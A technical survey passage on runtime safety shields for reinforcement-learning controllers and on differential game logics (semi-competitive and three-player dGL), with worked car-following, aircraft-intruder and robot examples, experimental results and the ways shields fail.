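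The case study with another actor is based on ACAS X. An intruder meets the agent's aircraft after 40 seconds. Every second, the agent chooses a vertical acceleration of up to 3 m/s². When they meet, the aircraft must be at least 500 m apart in height (the description also gives 200 m). Half of the intruders are compliant, meaning they never accelerate upwards if they start lower than the agent's aircraft, or downwards if they start higher. The shield treats any other intruder as an adversary that may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² in either direction.

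During an encounter, the agent can receive two independent signs that the intruder is compliant, one by radio after 5 seconds and one from the intruder's path after 10. Each sign has a 10⁻⁴ probability of wrongly indicating compliance. The allowed error probability per encounter is 10⁻⁷, so the agent needs both signs, which are both wrong with probability 10⁻⁸. A compliant intruder shows both signs 81% of the time, and the agent can then avoid it with a gentler manoeuvre.

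On each task, Feng and colleagues compared an agent with no shield, one with a fixed-bounds shield, and one with the adaptive shield. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Return without shield | Return with fixed shield | Return with adaptive shield | Crashes in training without shield | Crashes in 10,000 test steps without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 | 1.3 |
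| Train on varying tracks, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 | 0 |
| Train on varying tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft with an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 | 25 |

Neither shielded agent crashed in any of these tasks. An encounter with an intruder lasts 40 steps, so the unshielded aircraft failed to keep its distance in about one encounter in ten, both during and after training. The adaptive shield removed these failures with almost no loss of return, whereas the fixed shield lowered the return by about a third.

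The proof covers hostile intruders, including those that react to the agent, but each simulated intruder picked one acceleration and kept it for the whole encounter. The absence of crashes in simulation therefore confirms only that the shield works against intruders that do not react to the agent.

A larger budget makes the shield more permissive. With a budget of 10⁻³ per encounter, a single sign of compliance is enough, which probably explains why the return rose from 6.6 to 8.9. The aircraft had no crashes even with a budget of 10⁻¹. The train with noisy sensors did worse with that budget and crashed 124 times in training.

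Checking the actions and updating the bounds took at most 15% of the training time. Designing the shields took more effort. They required 32 separate proofs, 27 of which were automatic or needed only trivial help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced KeYmaera X user can do each of the other five in under an hour.

### Shields from timed games, value functions and grid worlds

UPPAAL Stratego builds its shields by solving games rather than by proof. It first computes every safe move, then learns which of them to use. According to *SOS* (2019), the first step ignores the model's probabilities, so the environment may do anything the model allows.

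Stratego's exact game solver handles only clocks. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that computes shields for hybrid systems, including systems whose controller does not act at regular intervals, and passes them to Stratego for learning. A shield can be stored as a decision tree, which compares one variable at a time with a threshold, and the tool replaces a large tree with a smaller one that permits exactly the same actions. According to Feng and colleagues, methods that divide a hybrid system into finitely many states often lose precision and safety.

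Safety filters based on the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs value function V are also shields, overriding the ordinary controller only when V falls to zero or below. *ConDR* tests such filters on simulated aircraft against an adversary that either always turns towards the protected aircraft or follows the worst-case strategy from a fixed DeepReach network. Each method started from the same 400 states per training run.

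In the aircraft tests, collision rates without a filter ranged from 8.5% to 26.5%. The *ConDR* filter had the lowest collision rate in every test, sometimes zero. It intervened at most half a percentage point more often than the other learned filters, except on a quadrotor, where it intervened in 1.4% of steps and DeepReach in 0.6%.

These are the clearest figures on interventions against an active opponent, but the aircraft's ordinary controller just flew straight ahead. The experiment shows how well a learned filter protects a naive controller, and gives little evidence of how it would affect a learning one. The worst-case adversary's moves also come from a network, so they may not be the worst possible.

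In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learning agent in a small grid world must reach its goal while an adversary tries to catch it. A program generates a model of the game automatically, and a solver computes the shield once before training, assuming the adversary plays as well as possible. The paper compares shields with different risk thresholds over five runs each, and reports that the agent can concentrate on its task because it doesn't have to learn to avoid capture by trial and error. This result does not carry over directly to vehicles because a grid world has no continuous motion.

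### How little of the evidence uses dGL

None of the learning experiments above uses a shield from a dGL proof. Fulton and Platzer's proofs and those of Feng and colleagues are in dL, and the other shields come from finite games, timed games or value functions.

The nearest link is the 2025 work on control envelopes by Kabra and colleagues. They show how to turn any inductive subvalue map into a game in which an untrusted controller makes Angel's choices, subject to the map's conditions. Demon plays the controller, as in the car formula earlier in this section, but Angel must still pass some tests. She loses if Demon reaches a choice where the map permits no action, so proving one formula shows both that the permitted actions are safe and that the learner always has one. The construction also covers loops that Angel must eventually leave, which a safety-only shield does not handle. The experiments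 measured how fast a program finds such maps, but did not test a learning agent constrained by one.

The aircraft games of Cleaveland and colleagues could in principle be used to build a shield against a manoeuvring intruder, but an engineer would have to add the limits on climb rates and pilot delay that those games omit.

### When shields fail

**An actor exceeds its assumed limits.** Suppose the gap in the car example is 9 m and the follower brakes immediately. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops 29 m ahead of the follower's starting point. The follower needs 33.3 m to stop, so it hits the lead car at about 7 m/s, even though the shield worked as designed. A model monitor would report the mismatch after half a second, when the follower is already braking as hard as it can.

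The designer must decide what the shield does after such a mismatch. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm then lets the agent take any action, because the proof no longer identifies the safe ones. They also tried rewarding the agent for returning to states that fit the model, which reduced the number of unsafe states. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields also stop restricting the learner once the environment departs from the automaton that models it, because the controller wins the game in that case. For a car, continuing to brake seems more sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover that either.

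The adaptive shield for aircraft relies on two signs that an intruder is complying, and their known error rates cover only accidental errors. A hostile pilot could give a false answer by radio, fly like a compliant intruder for ten seconds and then turn towards the agent. Both signs would be wrong at once, and the calculated error probability of 10⁻⁸ would not apply.

**Perception is wrong.** Suppose the true gap is 18 m but the sensor reads 23 m. The shield then lets the car accelerate, which can lead to the collision at 7 m/s described above. If the sensor's error is never more than 1 m, the shield can subtract 1 m from each reading and stay sound. The adaptive aircraft shield makes a similar correction for Gaussian errors in the intruder's height and speed. Neither correction helps if the system fails to detect another vehicle.

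*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies a related weakness in most learning methods with formal guarantees. They work with states that people have described in symbols, such as positions and speeds, while a real vehicle has to extract these from camera images. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a shield can decide from the current state alone if it receives that state without delay.

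**Separately proved shields can conflict.** Suppose the lead car's own shield brakes at 9 m/s² in an emergency, but the follower's proof assumes that the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The lead car's shield can then cause a collision while protecting the lead car, although each proof is correct. Similarly, in the aircraft example, two aircraft that start at almost the same height, with altitude sensors that are typically 20 m off, might each conclude that it is the higher one and climb. To rule out such cases, a proof has to cover both shields in one model. In 2021 Ingy Elsayed-Aly and colleagues published a method for shielding several learning agents together.

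**The agent cannot explore enough.** The robot at the river has to find a bridge that it can see only from nearby with its lamp on. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, it never became certain enough of the bridge's position to cross. Its return of −5.0 equals the penalty for spending all 50 steps on the wrong side with the lamp off.

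An agent trained with a shield may also fail to learn to avoid unsafe actions. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the training algorithm has to assign a reward to the rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe assigning either a punishment or the substitute's reward. The final policy may still contain unsafe actions if they are punished, and the agent has no reason to avoid them if they earn the substitute's reward. Feng and colleagues recorded the rejected action together with the outcome of the substitute. A policy trained this way may rely on the shield to correct it, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

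## The cost of assuming the worst, and games with partly shared goals

In the shield example, the follower was 18 m behind the lead car, and the shield made it brake although the lead car never slowed down. A worst-case guarantee leads to interventions like this. In the car-following game, how much the shield intervenes depends mostly on how hard the lead car may brake.

### Three gaps at 20 m/s

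In the earlier example, both cars drive at 20 m/s, and the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 6 m/s². To accelerate for one half-second cycle and then brake to a standstill, the follower needs 10.25 + 36.75 = 47.0 m of room.

The lead car's stopping distance, 20²/(2B), provides part of this room, and the gap must provide the rest. The table also gives the gap at which the follower may hold its speed, which is 10 + 33.3 m minus the lead car's stopping distance. The last column assumes that all cars are 5 m long and follow each other at that gap.

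| Hardest braking by the lead car | Its stopping distance | Gap needed to speed up | Gap needed to hold speed | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops instantly | 0 m | 47.0 m | 43.3 m | 1,490 |
| 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 22.0 m | 18.3 m | 3,090 |
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 13.7 m | 10.0 m | 4,800 |

The follower's brakes and reaction time are the same in every row. Just ruling out an instant stop by the car ahead doubles the number of cars that fit in the lane.

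The shorter gaps are safe only if the assumption about the lead car is true. Suppose the follower assumes the lead car will brake at 6 m/s² and speeds up at a gap just over 13.7 m, but the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The follower hits it after about 2.3 seconds, driving 8.6 m/s (31 km/h) faster.

### Robots that freeze

When a robot's surroundings are complex enough, as in a crowd, a cautious planner may classify every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem. Trautman's thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), notes that a feasible path typically exists in these situations.

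Worst-case reasoning easily produces this result. A pedestrian who walks at up to 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 6 m after four seconds, so a planner can treat a concourse 10 m wide as blocked by two pedestrians. Trautman and Krause found that neither the prediction for each person nor its uncertainty has much to do with the problem. People in a dense crowd make room for someone who approaches, and a planner that predicts each path as if the robot weren't there won't account for this, however accurate its predictions are otherwise.

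Newer evidence comes from pairs of vehicles that both follow the same decision rule. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), two small vehicles travel side by side past cones and sometimes want the same gap. The researchers compared several assumptions that each vehicle could make about its partner:

| Assumption about the partner | Result when both vehicles act on it |
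|---|---|
| It does the worst thing available | Progress falls by 0.054 (± 0.034); anticlockwise stalls rise from 0.08 to 0.42 per run |
| It will take the contested gap | Both defer; clockwise stalls rise from 0 to 0.42 per run, and progress there falls from 0.87 to 0.81 |
| It does the best thing available | No measurable effect |

When the researchers tested the rules against recordings of human drivers, the worst-case rule came closest to the distance people kept from each other (1.26 m against 1.44 m). Its loss of progress appeared only when the partner also had to decide. Tests on recorded traffic can therefore make a cautious planner look better than it is. But the loss is only about 1.6 times its stated uncertainty. Both vehicles also had a reason to cooperate, so the experiment provides little evidence about traffic with hostile or careless drivers.

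### The case for and against worst-case proofs

With a worst-case proof, the designer needs no model of what anyone else wants. The proof for the following car holds whether the lead driver is drunk, hostile, distracted or trying to help, as long as the lead car brakes no harder than B. It relies on no probability estimates that could be wrong, and it still holds if drivers change their habits, even to exploit the controller.

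However, a winning strategy may not exist. Suppose the car-following game also lets a car from the next lane move in front of the follower at any distance. Demon can then place that car one centimetre ahead and brake, whatever gap the follower had kept. The follower wins only if it starts at rest and never moves. The proof that it loses from every other state is correct, but it shows only that a driver who wanted a crash could cause one.

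Real drivers also want to avoid crashes, so a proof that assumes they want to crash requires a more cautious controller than necessary. *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic* (Butte and Platzer, 2025) makes the same point about pilots.

The disagreement is therefore about how far a controller may rely on other people wanting to avoid a crash. Several remedies rely on this to different degrees.

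### Bounds on the opponent

The simplest remedy is to lower B, as in the table. The proof treats B as a symbol and holds whenever B ≥ b, so it doesn't have to be redone for a new value. The new value still needs supporting evidence, because the follower rarely knows the lead car's brakes and tyres.

A controller can also estimate the bounds while it drives. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a planner that observes another car and updates the set of positions that car might reach. The researchers compare it with a version that always uses worst-case bounds of ±3 m/s² from earlier data. They report that the updating planner adjusts its speed and starts to move sideways early, without excessive caution.

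Even their "worst case" is much milder than an emergency stop at 8 m/s². Bounds from ordinary driving are a poor guide to emergencies, because a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes can still brake hard when a child runs into the road. If the driver brakes harder than the bound, the follower no longer has the distance that would have protected it, as in the collision at 8.6 m/s.

### Rules that assign responsibility

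A designer can limit what a car may do without being at fault, rather than what it can physically do. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules for self-driving cars, which researchers at Mobileye proposed in 2017, take this approach. Their minimum following distance uses the formula in condition E, with the follower's response time in place of T. Under these rules, a driver who cuts in too closely is responsible for the consequences.

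In dGL, such a rule becomes a test that Demon must pass. For the car that changes lanes at the start of a round, the move is:

(y := ∗; w := ∗; ?(w ≥ 0 ∧ y > x ∧ y + w²/(2B) > x + v²/(2b)))ᵈ

Demon may put the new car anywhere, at any speed, provided that the follower can still stop behind it. The test restores the invariant J, so the rest of the earlier proof still applies and the follower wins again. At 20 m/s with B = 8 m/s², the new car must leave a gap of 8.3 m. Real cars can change lanes during a round, so a practical rule must also allow for the follower's reaction time.

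The theorem now means that the follower never hits a car that obeyed the rule. If a car cuts in 5 m ahead and brakes at 8 m/s² while the follower immediately brakes at 6 m/s², they collide after 2.2 seconds with a speed difference of 4.5 m/s. The follower is not to blame for this crash, and the formula is still true because Demon lost by failing the test.

The designer must also show that the rule always leaves every driver a legal option, since otherwise the follower wins by default.

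### Probabilistic opponents

A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to the other driver's actions instead of giving that driver a goal. Butte calls such models games with one and a half players, because the half player acts at random and has no strategy. The model gives the probability of a crash, so a designer can weigh a rare danger against the drawback of keeping a longer gap.

Suppose the lead car brakes harder than 6 m/s² in one of every 100,000 half-second cycles. An hour has 7,200 cycles, so this happens about once in 14 hours of driving. If a follower keeps a gap based on 6 m/s² braking, its safety at that moment depends on its not being close behind and speeding up.

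Estimating the rate of a rare event takes a lot of data. To conclude with 95% confidence that the event occurs in fewer than one in a million cycles, an engineer needs about three million cycles, or 417 hours, without one. This calculation treats the cycles as independent, but hard braking comes in clusters, for example at the end of a traffic jam.

The follower's own behavior can also change the probabilities. A driver who feels crowded by a car 10 m behind may brake on purpose, which data from longer gaps would not predict. If the estimate is wrong, the calculated crash probability is wrong too. That probability also gives no guarantee for any single drive.

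### Semi-competitive games

In semi-competitive dGL, each player has their own goal, so both can win or both can lose. The formula ⟨α⟩(P, Q) means that Angel has a strategy to reach P in the game α, knowing that Demon wants Q. Likewise, [α](P, Q) means that Demon has a strategy to reach Q, knowing that Angel wants P.

Butte and Platzer fix how the players behave:

- A player never gives up a win to help the other.
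- If several options let a player win, the player picks one that also lets the other win, if there is one.
- A player who can't win doesn't help.

For example, ⟨(x := 1 ∪ x := 0)ᵈ⟩ x = 1 is false in dGL, since Demon picks 0. But ⟨(x := 1 ∪ x := 0)ᵈ⟩(x = 1, true) is true, because Demon wins either way and so picks 1 to help Angel.

The helping rule also keeps the logic monotone, meaning that enlarging both players' goals never makes either of them worse off. Suppose both players want x = 1 and Demon chooses x. He picks 1 and both win. If Demon's goal is then enlarged to "true", any value satisfies it, so without the helping rule he might pick at random and Angel may lose.

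In Butte and Platzer's example, two planes are on the ground. Angel needs 3 litres of orange juice and has plenty of tomato juice. Demon needs 5 litres of tomato juice and has plenty of orange. With o and t as the amounts delivered, the claim is:

o = 0 ∧ t = 0 → ⟨{t′ = 1}; {o′ = 1}ᵈ⟩(o = 3, t = 5)

Angel first pours tomato juice for Demon, and Demon then pours orange juice for her. If she stops at exactly 5 litres, his goal is met whatever he does next, so he gives her the 3 litres she needs. If she stops at 4, he has lost and has no reason to help. In zero-sum dGL, she can't win, because he controls the orange juice.

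A theorem splits every such formula into two simpler ones:

⟨α⟩(P, Q) ↔ ⟨α⁻ᵈ⟩(P ∧ Q) ∨ ⟨α⟩P

The game α⁻ᵈ is α without its dual operators, so one player makes all the choices. Angel therefore wins if some way of playing together meets both goals, or if she can win whatever her opponent does. Butte and Platzer argue that the players can decide at the start whether to cooperate or compete. They also prove the calculus sound and relatively complete. A proof in this calculus can keep the two cases together until near the end, whereas translating the formula into dGL doubles the work from the start. If the players' goals are exact opposites, no way of playing together can meet both, and the formula means the same as in dGL.

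The split also shows what Angel loses if Demon doesn't cooperate. If only the first half is true, she has no guarantee. In the juice example, she pours first and can't take the tomato juice back. Demon's only reason to keep his side of the exchange is the helping rule. Butte and Platzer leave the case of players who fail to cooperate to future work and note that such players would have to agree on cooperation explicitly.

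Another danger arises when each player relies on the other. Suppose two cars reach a junction, and each can go or yield. Car 1 wants to go without a crash, and its designer assumes that car 2 decides second and wants no crash. Car 2 would then yield after seeing car 1 go, so the semi-competitive formula is true. Car 2's designer makes the same assumption with the roles reversed and also proves a true formula. If both cars use their strategies, both go and they crash.

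Butte and Platzer's logic avoids this within a single formula, which contains both players' goals and a fixed order of moves, but it can't ensure that two manufacturers use the same formula. A more cautious design would prove safety against a worst-case opponent and rely on cooperation only for progress. At the junction, each car can always stay safe by yielding, but if both yield, they will stall like the vehicles among the cones.

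### Why the car game needs a third player

Semi-competitive dGL can't be applied directly to the car-following game. If both drivers want y > x, the claim becomes ⟨α×⟩(y > x, y > x), where α is one round. This formula is true whenever the cars aren't touching yet, even if the follower is one metre behind and 20 m/s faster. Demon controls the number of rounds, and because he now wants safety too, he ends the game before the first one.

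In the zero-sum game, a condition on the final state ensures safety throughout the drive only because Demon would stop at the moment of a crash. The player who decides when the drive stops therefore has to be someone who doesn't share the drivers' goal. Three-player dGL, which Butte published in July 2026, makes this possible.

### Coalitions and the goal constructor

The players are 1, 2 and 3, and a number on each operator shows who controls it. In α ∪₂ β, for example, player 2 chooses between α and β. A coalition is any non-empty group of players, so there are seven. Its members work together, and the players outside it may oppose them in any way they can.

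The goal constructor Ξ(P₁, P₂, P₃) takes the goals of three players and assigns each coalition the conjunction of its members' goals. For example, the coalition {1, 3} has to achieve P₁ ∧ P₃, and player 2 alone has to achieve P₂.

If C is a set of coalitions, ◇C means that at least one coalition in C can win, and □C means that all of them can. The brackets ⟨[ ]⟩ enclose the game.

In Butte's example, a car driver (player 1) and a motorcyclist (player 3) are out of fuel. The attendant at a remote filling station (player 2) has 5 litres left, just enough to get one of them to the next town, and doesn't care who buys it. With k litres in the car and m in the motorcycle, the claim is:

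k = 0 ∧ m = 0 → ◇C₁ : ⟨[{k′ = 1}₂ ∪₂ {m′ = 1}₂]⟩ Ξ(k = 5, true, m = 5)

C₁ is the set of all coalitions that include the driver. Each of them leads to a different question in ordinary dGL:

| Coalition | Goal | Game in dGL | Can it win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | k = 5 | {k′ = 1}ᵈ ∩ {m′ = 1}ᵈ | No, the attendant may serve the motorcyclist |
| {1, 2} | k = 5 | {k′ = 1} ∪ {m′ = 1} | Yes, the attendant fills the car for 5 units of time |
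| {1, 3} | k = 5 ∧ m = 5 | {k′ = 1}ᵈ ∩ {m′ = 1}ᵈ | No, neither member controls anything |
| {1, 2, 3} | k = 5 ∧ m = 5 | {k′ = 1} ∪ {m′ = 1} | No, only one tank gets any fuel |

The formula is true because of {1, 2}. With □ in place of ◇, it would be false.

### Back to two players

The third column of the table follows from a theorem that translates every three-player formula into ordinary dGL. The translation has three steps:

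1. Replace ◇C with an "or" over the coalitions in C, and □C with an "and", so that each remaining part concerns one coalition.
2. Merge the members of that coalition into Angel and everyone else into Demon.
3. Replace Ξ with the conjunction of the members' goals.

The merger goes through the game operator by operator:

| Three-player game | Player i is in the coalition | Player i is outside it |
|---|---|---|
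| α ∪ᵢ β | α ∪ β | α ∩ β |
| ?ᵢQ | ?Q | (?Q)ᵈ |
| {x′ = f(x) & Q}ᵢ | {x′ = f(x) & Q} | {x′ = f(x) & Q}ᵈ |
| α∗ⁱ | α∗ | α× |

Butte proves by induction on the structure of the game that each replacement keeps the winning region the same. If the coalition controls a loop, its winning region is the smallest set that contains the goal and every state from which the coalition can enter the set in one round. If someone else controls the loop, the winning region is the largest subset of the goal in which the coalition can stay for another round. These are the winning regions of α∗ and α× in dGL, respectively.

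Three-player dGL can be translated into dGL, so it expresses nothing that dGL can't, and Butte uses the translation to prove that its calculus is relatively complete. Its advantage is convenience, since the filling-station proof only has to separate the coalitions with the attendant from those without, rather than treat each one separately. Case studies and an implementation in a theorem prover are still future work.

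In the translation, each coalition keeps the same members throughout a game, although Butte describes coalitions as forming at will during play. To let the players regroup, the modeller has to add a second formula, with its own ◇ or □, after the first game. This doesn't allow regrouping in every round of a loop.

The diamond also shows only that a winning coalition could form. At the filling station, the driver and the motorcyclist can each win together with the attendant. Both claims are true, but only one of the two will reach the next town, so a driver who relied on the formula could still be stranded.

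In the car-following game, the follower is player 1, the lead driver is player 2, and player 3 controls the clock and the number of rounds. For the coalition {1}, the translation yields the worst-case game, in which the follower needs a gap of 22.0 m to speed up. The coalition {1, 2} can win from any positive gap if the speeds are equal, because the lead car can match the follower's acceleration. But if the follower speeds up one metre behind the lead car and the lead driver brakes at 8 m/s² instead, the cars touch after 0.45 seconds, before the follower's next decision.
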